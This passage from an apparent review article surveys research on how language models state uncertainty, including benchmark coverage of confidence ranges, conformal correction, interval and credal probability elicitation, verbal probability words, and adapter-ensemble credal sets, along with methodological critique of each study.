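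*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) avoids ambiguity by telling the model to express uncertainty about the population figure, not variation between individuals. The model must choose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and give its parameters. The benchmark contains 178 statistics: 43 on salaries, 61 on company finance and 74 on health. Many concern narrow groups, such as US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood, because the researchers drew the conditions at random.

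Renda and colleagues compare each model with a baseline, a simple statistical estimate based on five random records from the same group, such as five patients. The table shows the model's CRPS divided by the baseline's, so a number below 1 means the model did better.

| Model | Salaries | Health | Company finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.42 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| o3-mini | 3.17 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
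| Qwen3-235B | 2.50 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 1.86 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.56 | 2.76 | 1.13 |

Renda and colleagues describe the models' knowledge as equivalent to about five records. That is generous by the scores in the table, only one of which is below 1. The description better fits how often a model's central estimate was closer to the truth than the estimate from records. o4-mini was closer than the five-record estimate on 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the financial ones and 37% of the salaries. Against the thirty-record estimate, the shares were 38%, 51% and 9%.

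A model's distribution can be useful even when it is less accurate than an estimate from five records. When the researchers updated o4-mini's distribution on five records, the result beat the estimate from the records alone about 70% of the time in all three subjects.

Models tended to be too confident about health and company finance and too cautious about salaries, and they overestimated in every subject. Too many true values fell in the lowest quarter of the predicted distributions, so widening the distributions without shifting them lower would not fully fix the errors.

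### Ranges for future numbers

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026) tested eleven models on 1,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles. The articles reported the answers between September 2025 and January 2026, after every model's training cutoff. In the main test, a model could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles, dated January to August 2025, before giving a 90% range.

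None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. The lowest were GLM-4.7 at 62.7% and DeepSeek v3.2 at 61.5%.

These figures may overstate how well the models forecast, because some of the questions require little forecasting. Qin and Andriushchenko print three example questions. One is how much climate finance developed countries agreed to provide each year by 2035, but they had already agreed on $300 billion in November 2024. Another is the confirmed death toll of an Air India crash in June 2025, and the figure of 260 was public within weeks.

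Coverage depended heavily on the size of the answer. For answers between 1 and 10, most models covered more than 80%. For answers above 100,000, most covered less than 65%, and several covered less than half. To stop large numbers from dominating the average, Qin and Andriushchenko compute the interval score on logarithms, so that a range from 10 to 20 counts as being as wide as one from 1,000 to 2,000. GPT-5.1 did better on this score than GPT-5.4 because its ranges were narrower, even though its coverage was slightly lower, at 74.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide ranges but covered only 68.0% of answers.

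All the models gave wider ranges on questions where their estimates were further off. This suggests that the widths contain some information, but two of Qin and Andriushchenko's measurement choices weaken this evidence. They use the middle of the range as the estimate, and a very wide range often has a middle far from the truth. They also divide both width and error by the true value, so a small true value makes both look large.

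### Models released in late 2026

The newest models tested are much better at analysing data than those in the earlier tests, but their ranges are still too narrow. Leban, Saarinen and Sun published the *CausalDS* benchmark in July 2026 and later added models including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3. Each task includes a story and a table of artificial data, and many require an estimate of the size of a causal effect with a 95% range. The models write and run code to find the answer, so they calculate their ranges rather than recall them.

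Twelve models gave 2,231 ranges, of which 39% contained the true value. Coverage was 46% for GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest pass rate on the benchmark's yes-or-no and abstention tasks. GLM 5.3 had the highest coverage, and GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B had the lowest.

Coverage fell from 79% when the models could observe every variable in the story directly, apart from deliberately hidden ones, to 29% when important variables were available only through the noisiest measurements. In one task with noisy data, the true effect was −0.121. Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with a range from −0.048 to 0.013, and the ranges from all eight leading models excluded the true effect on every run. The noise had made the relationship look weaker than it was. Standard formulas for a range account for the limited number of rows in the table, but not for this kind of error.

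Leban and colleagues describe 72% of the ranges that missed the true value as centred on it but too narrow. Typically, these ranges needed to be 2.7 times as wide to include it. But their test for "centred" is lenient when effects are small, because they divide the error by one plus a measure of the effect's scale. The estimate of −0.017 passes, even though the true effect was seven times as large.

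*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (November 2026) asked two Gemini models and a Claude model to estimate the coefficients of statistical models without seeing the data. Their 95% ranges covered 90% to 100% of the coefficients for a diabetes dataset, but only 10% to 40% for a breast cancer dataset. Each dataset had ten coefficients, so one miss changes coverage by ten percentage points, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. A model's coverage on one subject is therefore a poor guide to its coverage on another.

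### What improves coverage

Better models usually give better ranges. Hobor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's ranges covered 42.6% of true values, while those of the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 covered 9.5%. Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models generally had higher coverage than older ones from the same company. But the ranges improve more slowly than the answers, as GPT-6 Astra's 46% shows. That figure isn't directly comparable with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.1%, since the tasks and the stated confidence both differ.

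More reasoning has helped some models and not others. Qin and Andriushchenko varied the setting that controls how much a model reasons, this time giving the model background information instead of a search tool. The table shows the coverage of the 90% ranges, in percent.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9 | 71.4 | 72.7 |
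| GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1 | not tested | 65.0 |

With about 1,000 questions per figure, only the seven-point gain for Claude Opus 4.5 is clearly larger than chance would produce. Hobor and colleagues found that more effort widened ranges on average but did not significantly change coverage. Renda and colleagues found no important difference for o4-mini. Such comparisons can mislead if a model answers more questions at one setting than at another. In the tests by Hobor and colleagues, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no valid answer to 89% of questions at low effort because it used up its allowance before answering, and the questions it did answer were easier.

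In the forecasting test, access to news helped the weaker models most and may have reduced coverage for some stronger ones. Coverage for GPT-5.1 was 74.6% with the search tool but at least 76.0% with supplied background, and coverage for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 68.0% with search but at least 69.9% without it. Coverage was about 86% on questions where a model stopped after one round of searching, but 65% where it took five. Qin and Andriushchenko reasonably attribute this to harder questions needing more searches.

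In a small experiment by Hobor and colleagues, web search made estimates less accurate overall. The median error more than doubled for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rose by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's apparent improvement was not statistically significant. The results probably differ from those in forecasting because recent news bears directly on next month's figures, whereas a search for an unpublished statistic mostly returns figures for other groups or years. The experiment did not measure coverage.

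**Prompt wording.** Qin and Andriushchenko found that models' ranges contained the correct answer more often when the prompt stated a confidence level. GPT-5.4's coverage rose from 68.2% with no stated level to 75.3% when they asked for 90%, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 67.0% to 73.6%. When they raised the stated level from 80% to 90% and then 95%, the ranges widened each time, but coverage rose much less than the stated level, so the gap between the two grew.

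The format of the answer seems to matter little. Renda and colleagues asked for the parameters of a distribution, for five percentiles, or for a mean and standard deviation, and found no important difference. However, *WhatIf-Bench*, an October 2026 test of time-series forecasts, asked language models only for the median because asking for many quantiles led to formatting errors that persisted when the researchers tried again.

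### Why the ranges are too narrow

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model draws on only part of its own distribution each time it answers. If that part always contains 65% of the probability but its position varies at random between answers, a model that correctly reports the middle 99% of it will cover 0.99 × 65%, or about 64%, of the true values. For a 90% range, the figure is about 59%. These figures are close to the coverage they found with GPT-4o-mini, which also changed little with the stated confidence.

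The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to ask the same question many times and take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that, if the theory is right, this recovers the correct 90% range however narrow the tunnel is.

But they assume the tunnel and do not test it by asking the same question repeatedly. If the tunnel exists, a model's ranges should vary widely between repeats. With a 65% tunnel, the lower end of a 90% range would fall anywhere from about the 3rd to the 38th percentile of the full distribution. If a model gives nearly the same narrow range each time, the theory is wrong for that model and the remedy will not work. A simpler explanation also fits the coverage figures. Models may have learned what ranges usually look like in human writing and adjust them little for the stated confidence level. Neither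 explanation accounts for ranges that models calculate with code, which more often go wrong because the formula leaves out a source of error.

### Correcting ranges with past questions

A user who can't make a model give wider ranges can widen them afterwards. *Conformal prediction* does this with a record of how far the model's earlier ranges missed. For 90% ranges, the version that Epstein and colleagues use works as follows:

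1. Collect *n* questions with known answers that resemble the new ones, and ask the model for a 90% range on each.
2. Measure how far each true value lies outside its range. If it lies inside, record the distance to the nearer end as a negative number.
3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. Subtract this distance from the lower end of every new range and add it to the upper end.

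With 19 past questions, the position is 18, so the correction uses the second-largest distance. If that distance is 12, a new range of [50, 70] becomes [38, 82]. If the distance is negative, the past ranges were too wide and the correction narrows the new range.

The method works because a new question of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. The probability is therefore at least 18 in 20 that its distance is no larger than the one in position 18, in which case the corrected range contains the true value. This holds however the model arrived at its ranges.

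On the Fermi questions, the correction brought coverage close to the stated level for all three models. It also improved the interval scores, where lower is better:

| Model | 90% ranges | 90%, corrected | 99% ranges | 99%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 20.8 | 237.6 | 109.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.0 | 21.6 | 321.9 | 122.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 28.9 | 23.3 | 318.6 | 125.3 |

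Using GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities instead of its stated range also raised coverage, to between 85% and 90%. This method used no past questions, but it made the model's 90% score worse.

Hobor and colleagues scale the correction to the width of each range, because adding the same distance to every range makes little sense when some answers are percentages and others are salaries. They divide each error by the width of the model's range, find the cut-off among these ratios, and multiply it by the width of each new range. This brought coverage close to 95% in most of their groups of questions, but the corrected ranges were very wide. Hobor and colleagues describe them as two to five times as wide as the originals, because the multiplier was usually between 2 and 5. But the multiplier applies to the full original width on *each* side of the estimate, so the corrected ranges are actually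 four to ten times as wide. For example, an estimate of 20% with a range of 18% to 22% becomes 12% to 28% with a multiplier of 2, and 0% to 40% with a multiplier of 5.

A confidence target of 95% or higher also requires more past questions than the minimum of 15 per model and subject that Hobor and colleagues recommend. With 15 questions and a 95% target, the formula in step 3 calls for the 16th distance, but there are only 15. A 95% target needs at least 19 questions, and a 99% target needs at least 99. Even with those minimums, the largest miss sets the correction for every new range. Hobor and colleagues had at most about 30 past questions in each group, so one unusually bad answer could make all the corrected ranges in that group too wide.

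The guarantee applies only on average, so coverage can still fall short for part of the data, as *PRecover 1.0* (2026) notes for a model of physical processes. A correction based on all of the forecasting questions would probably make ranges for small numbers too wide and leave ranges for very large ones too narrow. The guarantee also fails if the new questions differ from the old ones. This is a serious limitation for forecasts of unprecedented events, which have no similar questions with known answers. A corrected range also no longer represents what the model believes, because its width depends on the model's past errors.

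Some developers set the width of the range themselves instead of using the model's. *LEAP* (September 2026), a forecasting method, takes a central estimate from the model and sets the uncertainty by a fixed rule based on recorded facts about the evidence. This makes the width easier to audit, but its quality depends on the rule.

Training may offer a better solution, and Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their logarithmic interval score as a reward. Training on average loss undermines honest intervals for probabilities, but it suits intervals for quantities because the range with the lowest average loss has the correct quantiles as its ends. For a group of questions that a model cannot tell apart, the training would push the model towards a range with 5% of the true values below it and 5% above it.

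## Asking a model for lower and upper probabilities

The simplest way to get a probability interval from a language model is to ask for one. The request doesn't reward an honest answer, so experiments are needed to show whether the intervals mean anything. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, which Yang, Muandet and colleagues presented at a conference on uncertainty in AI in August 2026, reports the main direct test. No independent group appears to have repeated it yet. The test questions have known answers, so the results concern what models know, not how well they forecast.

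One example question is which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, with England, Wales, the United Kingdom and India as the possible answers. England and Wales hosted it together, and both are in the United Kingdom, so three of the four answers are defensible. A model might give England 50% because the question is ambiguous or because it has no information about who the hosts were.

Yang and colleagues call uncertainty first-order if it comes from a question having several right answers, because no further knowledge would remove it. They call all other uncertainty second-order. By this definition, a model that is unsure which city is the capital of Australia has only second-order uncertainty, because the question has only one right answer.

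### Four ways to ask

Each of the four prompts gives the model a question and a list of candidate answers. If the question is open-ended, the model writes the list first.

| Prompt | What the model gives for each answer | Uncertainty score for the question |
|---|---|---|
| Betting prices | The most one should pay for a bet that returns $1 if the answer is right | How evenly the prices are spread (their entropy) |
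| Probability interval | The smallest plausible probability and the largest defensible one | One minus the sum of the lower probabilities |
| Credal set | A single probability, from each of several models or runs | The same, using the lowest probability that any model or run gave |
| Possibility values | A plausibility from 0 to 1, also for "none of these" | The second-highest value divided by the highest |

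The betting prompt elicits a maximum buying price, which in the theory of imprecise probability is a *lower* probability. A model with no information about the answers could reasonably offer almost nothing for any of them. The prompt requires the prices to add up to exactly $1, which rules this out and forces a precise forecast. It can also obscure the reason for the uncertainty. Prices of 50 cents each for England and Wales could mean that both are right, or that only one is and the model can't determine which.

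The credal-set prompt differs slightly from the interval prompt because it asks how likely each answer is as a *response*. A popular misconception, for example, is a likely response even though it is wrong. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* gets its credal set from trained add-ons instead of prompting the model for it.

Possibility values don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a model can give "none of these" a high value without lowering the others. If England gets 1, Wales 0.9 and India 0.1, the score is 0.9, because Wales is nearly as plausible as England.

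A program checks the betting prices and intervals for consistency and repeats the query if the check fails. The prices must add up to $1. For intervals, Yang and colleagues describe two conditions, that the lower probabilities add up to at most 1 and the upper probabilities to at least 1, but they enforce only the first. If a question has only two possible answers and a model gives them [0.3, 0.4] and [0.2, 0.3], the intervals pass the check, but no probability distribution fits them because the upper probabilities add up to only 0.7.

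Enforcing both conditions would still let some inconsistent intervals through. The intervals [0.1, 0.9] and [0.1, 0.2] meet both, but if the second answer has at most a 20% chance, the first must have at least an 80% chance. Yang and colleagues also don't report how often the models failed the check. That rate would help show how well the models understood the request.

### Turning the intervals into a score

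Suppose a model gives four answers lower probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. These add up to 0.85, so the score is 0.15, which is the share of probability the model has not assigned to any particular answer. A precise forecast scores 0, and four vacuous intervals score 1.

This score approximates *maximum mean imprecision*, which for these intervals is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of answers, such as "the first or the third". Computing it exactly takes too long when there are many answers, because each extra answer doubles the number of groups. The score is never lower than the exact value, though it can be higher because it ignores the upper probabilities. The table shows two sets of upper probabilities that the model might have given.

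| Answer | Lower probability | Upper probability, first case | Upper probability, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In the first case, any one answer could receive all of the open 15%, so the largest gap is 0.15. In the second, no answer can receive more than five percentage points of it, so the largest gap is 0.05. The shortcut gives 0.15 in both cases.

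Yang and colleagues instead judge whether a particular answer is right by the width of its interval, which does depend on the upper probability. This is a strange way to judge correctness because an answer with the interval [0.40, 0.45] counts as more trustworthy than one with the wider interval [0.80, 0.95], even though the model gives the first answer less than a 50% chance of being right.

### A test with scrambled words

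Yang and colleagues first tested their scores on a puzzle in which they could control both kinds of uncertainty. A fixed rule replaces each letter of a word with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, then moves the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes RNCCY. Each letter then switches to lower case with probability *p*. GPT-5-mini saw up to 80 examples and had to transform a new word.

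Nobody can predict which letters will be in lower case, so raising *p* should increase only first-order uncertainty. More examples make the rule clearer, so they should reduce only second-order uncertainty. The researchers ran each setting 25 times, with five random seeds for each of five sets of examples.

| Score | More lower-case noise (80 examples) | More examples (noise fixed at 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
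| Plain confidence | Rose | Did not fall |
| Betting prices | Rose | Not reported |
| Probability intervals | Stayed roughly flat | Fell along with the error rate |
| Credal set | Stayed roughly flat | Fell |
| Possibility values | Moved somewhat, then levelled off | Fell |

This is the best evidence that a model's intervals can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The intervals changed with how much the model could learn about the rule, and hardly at all with noise it couldn't predict. But the missing result matters, because the betting-price score would not measure first-order uncertainty alone if it also fell as the number of examples increased.

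The comparison may also be unfair to plain confidence. With *p* at 0.25, a four-letter answer has a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of being entirely in capitals, so a model that has fully learned the rule could reasonably stay quite uncertain about the exact string. Yang and colleagues ignore capitals when marking, so they treat this uncertainty as a failure to adjust to the lower error rate.

The direction in which the scores change is more informative than their size. As the error rate fell from about 0.5 to about 0.1, the credal-set score stayed between roughly 0.5 and 0.65. A user who interpreted a score of 0.5 literally would think the model was still very uncertain about the rule.

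The researchers used the same puzzle to test a group of models. GPT-5-mini listed candidate answers that differed only in their capitals, and GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano each assigned every candidate a probability. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three probabilities predicted which candidates were correct much better than their average did. This result is hard to interpret, because the gap must be small whenever all three models put a candidate near zero. The gap therefore partly measures the probability the models assign to a candidate, as well as how much they disagree.

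### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Yang and colleagues next tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 questions from each of three datasets, with five repeats. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam, and MAQA and AmbigQA contain open-ended questions. In this part, the researchers kept only the questions with one right answer.

They measured each method by its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An uninformative score gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. One method in the table asks the model for its four best guesses with a probability for each, then uses only the probability of the top guess.

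| Model and dataset | Plain confidence | Four guesses | Interval | Credal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.8587 | 0.8725 | 0.8617 | 0.8798 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.7577 | 0.7668 | 0.7709 | 0.7753 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.7756 | 0.7666 | 0.7713 | 0.7932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.7326 | 0.7652 | 0.7857 | 0.7466 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.6889 | 0.7027 | 0.7303 | 0.6978 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.6688 | 0.6698 | 0.7128 | 0.5982 |

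Intervals had the best average rank of the ten methods tested, 2.33, compared with 4.17 for plain confidence. But almost all of the improvement came from one model. Averaged over the three datasets, intervals beat plain confidence by 0.046 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and by only 0.004 with GPT-5. On MMLU-Pro with GPT-5, the difference was 0.003, smaller than the standard deviations across repeats, which were 0.008 for intervals and 0.019 for plain confidence. On AmbigQA with GPT-5, plain confidence was slightly ahead. Average rank ignores the size of these differences, so a lead of 0.003 counts as much as a lead of 0.05.

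The interval prompt makes the model consider several answers, which may account for some of the gain. With Gemini, asking for four guesses improved on plain confidence by about a third as much as asking for intervals did. With GPT-5, intervals and four guesses performed about equally well.

The credal-set method did best on all three datasets with GPT-5, but with Gemini on AmbigQA it did much worse than plain confidence. It also needed five runs per question, whereas the interval prompt takes about as much compute as asking for plain confidence.

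Questions with several right answers need a different score. Betting prices detected these questions best of the four methods, ahead of asking the model how likely a question was to be ambiguous. For a mixture of ambiguous and clear questions, Yang and colleagues multiplied the betting-price score by one of the three second-order scores, and the product predicted errors better than the methods they compared it with.

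### What the ranking does not establish

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model halved the width of every interval, its AUROC would be the same, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the intervals are the right width. It also doesn't show that they are in the right place. Testing their calibration would require comparing the number of right answers with the sums of the lower and upper probabilities. Yang and colleagues had the data for this comparison but did not report it.

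The results also leave open whether the width adds information beyond what a single probability would give. A model that is almost sure of an answer might give [0.97, 0.99], which is narrow partly because there is little room below 1. Width could therefore predict correctness only because it reflects how high the probabilities are. One could test this by comparing the width with the midpoint or lower end of the same interval, but Yang and colleagues compare it only with answers to other prompts.

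They also test second-order uncertainty more directly. For each question, they build a reference distribution from how often the question and each answer appear together in a large body of text, then measure how far the model's own distribution is from it. The interval score followed this distance more closely than plain confidence did. This is useful evidence, but it treats frequency in text as the truth, so a model could repeat a widespread error with complete precision and still match the reference perfectly.

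Honesty is even harder to test. The betting prompt tells the model to maximize expected profit, but there is no profit, and the interval prompt doesn't mention a reward. A model trained to sound confident could narrow all its intervals and still rank its answers correctly.

### Answers that match the highest lower probability

Yang and colleagues also used AmbigQA to compare each model's chosen answers with those that different decision rules would choose. The rule that chooses the answer with the highest lower probability matched the models' choices most often. Choosing the answer with the highest upper probability matched less often, as did two rules that use precise probabilities.

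For a bet that pays only if the answer is right, choosing the answer with the highest lower probability is Γ-maximin. Knowing whether models follow this rule would be useful because some methods that reward honest intervals depend on it. But when one answer has both the highest lower probability and the highest upper probability, choosing by lower probability and choosing by upper probability give the same result, so only questions where the two rules pick different answers can distinguish between them. A model might also raise the lower probability of whichever answer it already prefers.

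*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that models choose cautiously. It had models choose between betting on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls and making the same bet on an urn with an unknown mixture. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, a much stronger preference than people usually show. A forecaster who used Γ-maximin and had no idea of the mixture would also choose the known urn. But this famous experiment is probably in the models' training data, so they may have learned the usual answer rather than a general rule. One small model seemed neutral, but its choices mostly followed the order in which the urns were presented.

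### Do the ranges narrow with more evidence?

The scrambled-word puzzle suggests that they can. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tried something similar with everyday situations and newer models. Each item pairs a scene with a statement about it, such as wet ground and the claim that it has rained. The model estimates the probability of the statement, then estimates it separately with one extra sentence of evidence for or against it. In one version, the model gives five probabilities for the same statement and a weight for each, so the answer is a small second-order distribution, not an interval.

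The table shows how the spread (the weighted standard deviation of the five estimates) changed in seven of the fifteen configurations. The last column compares evidence introduced by "Someone said that" with the same evidence presented as something the model had learned.

| Model | Spread before the evidence, in points | Change after the evidence | Spread after hearsay, compared with fact |
|---|---|---|---|
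| GPT-6.1 Sol | 9.2 | −18% | +9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 9.0 | −17% | +6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 8.8 | −15% | +11% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.7 | −11% | +7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7.0 | −10% | +9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8 | +2% | −13% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 17.5 | +4% | 0% |

Of the other eight configurations, six narrowed and two widened. The changes are small, at less than two points for every model in the table. Jhang devised this analysis after seeing the main results.

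The larger models give narrower ranges after evidence and slightly wider ones when the evidence is hearsay, as one would hope. But simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model's estimates run from 40% to 60%, and it then receives evidence that multiplies the odds of the statement by four. Updating every estimate by that factor gives a range of about 73% to 86%. The range has shrunk from 20 points to 13, even though the disagreement about the starting odds has not changed. If hearsay only doubles the odds, the range is 57% to 75%, or 18 points.

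A better test would add evidence without changing the central estimate. The students who watched draws from bags of coloured chips faced such a test when half the chips drawn were green. It would be easy to give a language model the same draws.

Asking for several estimates can also change the forecast itself. When OLMo-2 gave a single probability, evidence moved it in the right direction by an average of 20.0 points. When it gave five weighted estimates, their average moved by only 6.3 points. The movement fell from 18.6 to 10.7 points for Qwen3-8B, but only from 25.3 to 22.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Asking a small model for a range may therefore make its forecast less responsive to evidence.

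*Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a language model observations one at a time and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its own output. This confidence fell and later recovered as observations accumulated. It also depended on the order of the observations, whereas a standard statistical model reached the same final state in any order. The language model's confidence therefore did not depend only on the amount of evidence it had, though confidence measured this way may differ from a stated interval.

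### Rewording the question

An interval is of little use if rewording the question slightly produces a very different interval. Yang and colleagues used one wording for each prompt, and no published study appears to have asked models the same interval question in many different wordings.

The nearest evidence is discouraging. When Jhang kept the request for five estimates but dropped the weights, the spread of the estimates fell from 15.2 to 6.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and from 22.3 to 7.9 points for GPT-4.1-mini. The models had the same evidence both times, so more than half of their apparent uncertainty depended on the format. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the scale, for example from 0–1 to 0–10, and asked for "confidence" instead of "probability", and found that single confidence figures were also sensitive to the prompt. Larger models were more stable.

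A model's answers also vary when the wording stays the same. Jhang repeated some questions and found that single probabilities changed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2 and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. For the smaller models, a change of several points in one end of an interval could easily be noise.

### Confidence in a forecast

Models have had little success at stating how much to trust their own probabilities on questions about the future. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, trained a small model to turn another model's forecast into a second-order distribution. They used 11,355 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The width of that distribution predicted forecasting errors more reliably than the original model's stated confidence.

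The small model could not learn from outcomes alone how wide its distributions should be because, as Bengs and colleagues had pointed out, yes-or-no outcomes cannot distinguish between distributions with the same average. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the model to match the spread of human opinion, which they measured by the disagreement between forecasters on Metaculus and by the movement of the price over time on Polymarket. The width partly predicts how much people would disagree, which is useful but may be a poor guide when everyone is relying on the same weak evidence.

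### Words as ranges

Models often express uncertainty in words such as "likely" and "unlikely", which most readers take as rough ranges. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) report in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that studies have found people using or interpreting "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also judge "possible" to mean a higher probability when it describes deafness than when it describes insomnia, an equally common but milder condition.

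A speaker can use a vague word to express a precise belief. A model with a probability of exactly 70% might write "likely", which readers might take to mean anything from 55% to 85%. That range comes from how readers interpret the word, and it would be just as wide if the model had excellent evidence. A number can also be less exact than it looks. Ulmer and colleagues note that people often use round figures such as 50% as approximations.

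*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) compared 19 models with human norms drawn from 20 earlier studies. Each model was asked ten times to put a number on each of eleven probability expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most of the others, the models gave higher numbers than people do. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people.

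If models use these words the same way in their answers, readers will tend to underestimate the probabilities that models assign to them. A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" would be more reassured than the model's number justifies. The gap seemed about two points larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but Petridis and colleagues treat this as only suggestive. They tested the words in isolation and with one wording of the instructions, so the gap could be different in a full answer.

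Another test checked whether models use probability words consistently. A model turned a number into a word, then turned the word back into a number in a separate query. GPT-5.5's second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points. Always answering 50 would give an average error of about 25 points, and four of the 19 models did worse, including GPT-5.4 nano at 26.8. For the best models, then, a probability word has a fairly definite meaning, and much of the imprecision arises when a person reads it.

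One could correct for the mismatch by learning what each word means when a particular model uses it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, start with a table of 115 expressions and the average number people attach to each. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 use such expressions when answering questions, and tested how well the human numbers separated right answers from wrong ones. The numbers did better than chance in seven of eight cases, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

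Duan and colleagues then replaced the human numbers with ones fitted to each model's record. If a model is right 80% of the time when it says "likely", the fitted value for "likely" will be close to 0.8. Because some words are too rare to fit on their own, the method also pulls words with similar meanings towards similar values. The fitted values predicted errors better than other single-answer methods did, and about as well as methods that sample many answers. However, each word still becomes a precise probability, so a reader learns how often the model is right when it says "likely" but not whether the evidence in a particular case was strong or weak.

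A developer can also define probability phrases in the prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives models ten phrases to choose from, each with its own range, such as 0.3 to 0.4 for "Unlikely" and 0.9 to 1.0 for "Almost certain". These definitions remove the dispute over what each phrase means. But every range is 0.1 wide, so a model with almost no evidence has to give as narrow a range as one with a great deal.

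## Deriving sets of probabilities from several models or from a model's internals

A developer who doubts the intervals a model gives can compute an interval instead, usually by getting a probability from each of several models and taking the lowest and highest. No model has to report an interval, so the developer doesn't need a way to reward honest ones. But the interval's width depends on which models the developer chose, and it measures ignorance only if the models' probabilities differ more when they have less relevant information.

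### Several versions of one model

In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin created several versions of one model by training different *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra weights that leave the original model unchanged. They trained five adapters each for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, at about one GPU-hour per adapter. The adapters differ in size, learning rate, training sample and the parts of the network they modify.

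The adapters' distributions form a credal set, which gives each answer a lower and an upper probability. The table shows an invented example with three adapters and a question about the capital of Australia.

| Answer | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Adapter 3 | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

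The system gives an answer only if its lower probability is above the upper probability of every other answer. Canberra's lower probability of 0.50 is above Sydney's upper probability of 0.45, so the system answers "Canberra" with a confidence of 0.50. Averaging the adapters would give 0.60.

If a fourth adapter gives the three cities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, Canberra's lower probability falls to 0.40. This is below Sydney's upper probability of 0.45, so the system returns both cities instead of committing to one. E-admissibility would still keep only Canberra, because all four adapters rank it first. The system's commitment rule, called *interval dominance*, is more cautious because it compares the lowest probability for one answer with the highest for another, even when they come from different adapters.

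### Tokens and meanings

Manchingal and colleagues apply this rule in two ways. *Credal Token Commitment* applies it to the first token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. This suits multiple-choice questions, where the first token is the letter of an option, but it can fail on free-form answers for trivial reasons. In one example, a passage describes the special holiday meals families make for Diwali, and the question is what they make. The five adapters gave "special" probabilities between 0.029 and 0.938, mainly because two of them put more probability on the capitalised "Special". Four tokens remained, so the system did not commit.

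*Credal Semantic Commitment* compares complete answers by what they mean:

1. The adapters write out complete answers, dropping any partial answer whose upper probability is below the lower probability of a finished one.
2. Each adapter judges whether pairs of answers mean the same thing, and the system groups two answers only if every adapter agrees.
3. For each adapter, the system adds up the probabilities of all the answers in a group. The lowest of these totals is the lower probability of that meaning.
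4. For the upper probability, it first adds to each total the probability that the adapter gives to answers nobody wrote out, then takes the highest.
5. It commits if only one meaning survives and the lower probability of that meaning is at least as large as the largest unwritten share.

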